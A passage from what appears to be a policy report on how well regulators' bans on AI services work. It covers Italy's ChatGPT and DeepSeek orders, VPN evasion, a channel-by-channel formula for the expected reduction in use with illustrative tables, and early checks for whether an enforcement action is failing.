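The 50% figure covers only one kind of activity. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no clear effect on these programmers' total activity or on programmers without a listed organisation. *Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban using a different measure of output and found an 8.7% fall in the first week.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also checked whether people got around the ban. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mix of other EU countries chosen to resemble Italy before the ban. Searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose significantly more in Italy than in the synthetic version. *Beyond Code* considered only the first week in its main check on evasion because more evasion later would make the ban look weaker than it was. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) treats its results for the ban as a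 lower bound for the same reason.

VPN use would cause the opposite error in counts of website visits. A GitHub profile still identifies a programmer as Italian when they use a VPN, but if an Italian opens DeepSeek through a server in France, a traffic company may record the visit as French. Italy's total would then be too low and France's too high, and both errors would make the order seem more effective than it was.

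A study of the DeepSeek order would face other difficulties that the ChatGPT studies did not:

- DeepSeek's website stayed open to Italians, so any effect would probably be smaller.
- AGCM dates the app's worldwide release to 15 January 2025 and its removal from Italian stores to after 29 January. That leaves only about two weeks of earlier data for the app, although Italians had been able to use the website since November 2023.
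- The removal and the Garante's order came almost together, so researchers could measure only their combined effect.
- Other European authorities soon opened inquiries or issued warnings, which makes their countries less suitable for comparison.

Researchers would need daily usage figures for both the website and the app, because people who couldn't install the app may have used the website instead. They would also need to check that usage in the comparison countries had followed a similar trend before the order. Nobody appears to have published such a study of DeepSeek.

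South Korea may offer a better test of a delisting's effect because DeepSeek's app left the app stores there and returned ten weeks later, giving researchers two changes to examine. If use fell relative to use in similar countries after the withdrawal and recovered after the return, the delisting would be a likely cause. If it fell and stayed low, people had probably lost interest for other reasons.

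### Adding up the channels

An authority can make a rough forecast before it acts. It needs to list the channels through which people use a model and estimate three things for each: the channel's share of all use (s), the fraction of that use the measure would block (b), and the fraction of blocked use that would move to another channel (d, for displacement). The expected reduction in use is then:

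R = Σ s × b × (1 − d)

The symbol Σ means doing the multiplication for each channel and adding up the results. Someone who switches from DeepSeek to ChatGPT doesn't count as displaced if the authority aims to reduce use of DeepSeek.

Both examples below have invented numbers and cover use in the three months after enforcement. In the first, app stores delist a chatbot. In the second, a hosting platform deletes an image model and stops the demos that run it.

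| Measure | Channel | Share of use | Blocked | Displaced | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App delisting | App already installed | 50% | 0% | – | 0% |
| | New installations | 15% | 90% | 60% | 5.4% |
| | Website | 35% | 0% | – | 0% |
| | **Total** | **100%** | | | **5.4%** |
| Host takedown | New downloads from the host | 40% | 95% | 80% | 7.6% |
| | Demos on the host | 20% | 95% | 50% | 9.5% |
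| | Copies already downloaded | 30% | 0% | – | 0% |
| | Other sites | 10% | 0% | – | 0% |
| | **Total** | **100%** | | | **17.1%** |

In the app example, the most important assumption is the share of use that delisting can affect. Even if the stores blocked every new installation and nobody moved to the website, use would fall by only 15%, because the other 85% comes through the website and existing apps. A block by the developer could cover all three channels. If it stopped everyone at first and 20% returned through VPNs, use would fall by 80%. This is why it mattered so much that DeepSeek kept serving Italians after the Garante's order.

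For the host takedown, displacement matters most. Blocking 100% instead of 95% would raise the total reduction only from 17.1% to 18%, while halving displacement in both channels would raise it to about 37%. The host would therefore gain more by looking for re-uploads than by perfecting the first removal.

Displacement is also the number for which authorities have the least evidence. About a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted turned up in one archive on Hugging Face, but if those were the most popular models, they may have accounted for much more than a tenth of use. Displacement can also grow as people find the new copies, so a forecast for the first week may greatly underestimate displacement in the third month.

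The formula measures use, but harm may change by a different amount. Suppose a tenth of an image model's users cause nine tenths of the harm, and all of them find another copy. Even if everyone else stopped, harm would fall by no more than a tenth. Enforcement against undressing websites could reduce harm by more than it reduces use, because a teenager acting on impulse can do serious harm and may not look for a replacement.

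### Signs of failure within weeks

An authority usually can't show within weeks that harm has fallen, but it can find out quickly if an action isn't working. It should record availability and use before it announces anything, since it may be unable to reconstruct them later. It can then check the following:

- **On the first day, and every few days afterwards:** can someone on an ordinary local connection open the service, log in with an old account, create a new one and get an answer? If a prohibited service still works after the deadline, the company hasn't complied.
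- **In the first week:** has the company confirmed receipt and explained what it will change? If the order depends on internet providers or app stores, do they have a legal duty to help?
- **In the first two weeks:** does the deleted file appear under another name or on another site? The authority should look for altered copies as well as exact ones, for example by testing models with similar descriptions.
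- **In the first month:** have searches for VPNs or for the service's new address risen more than in similar countries? A rise suggests evasion, although it doesn't show how many people succeeded.
- **After about a month:** has local use fallen compared with those countries? A worldwide total can't answer this, as with Clothoff, whose visits had grown by the month of its Italian ban.

DeepSeek's website would have failed the first of these checks as soon as the Garante's order took effect. Il Sole 24 Ore wrote that the word "blocks" in the authority's announcement sounded optimistic in hindsight.

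These checks are more useful if the authority decides in advance how it will respond to the results. For example, it could give a developer two weeks to block local visitors. During that time, the authority could prepare a request to internet providers, if the law allows one. For a host takedown, it could agree with the platform that staff will review any re-upload within a day if it exceeds a set number of downloads.
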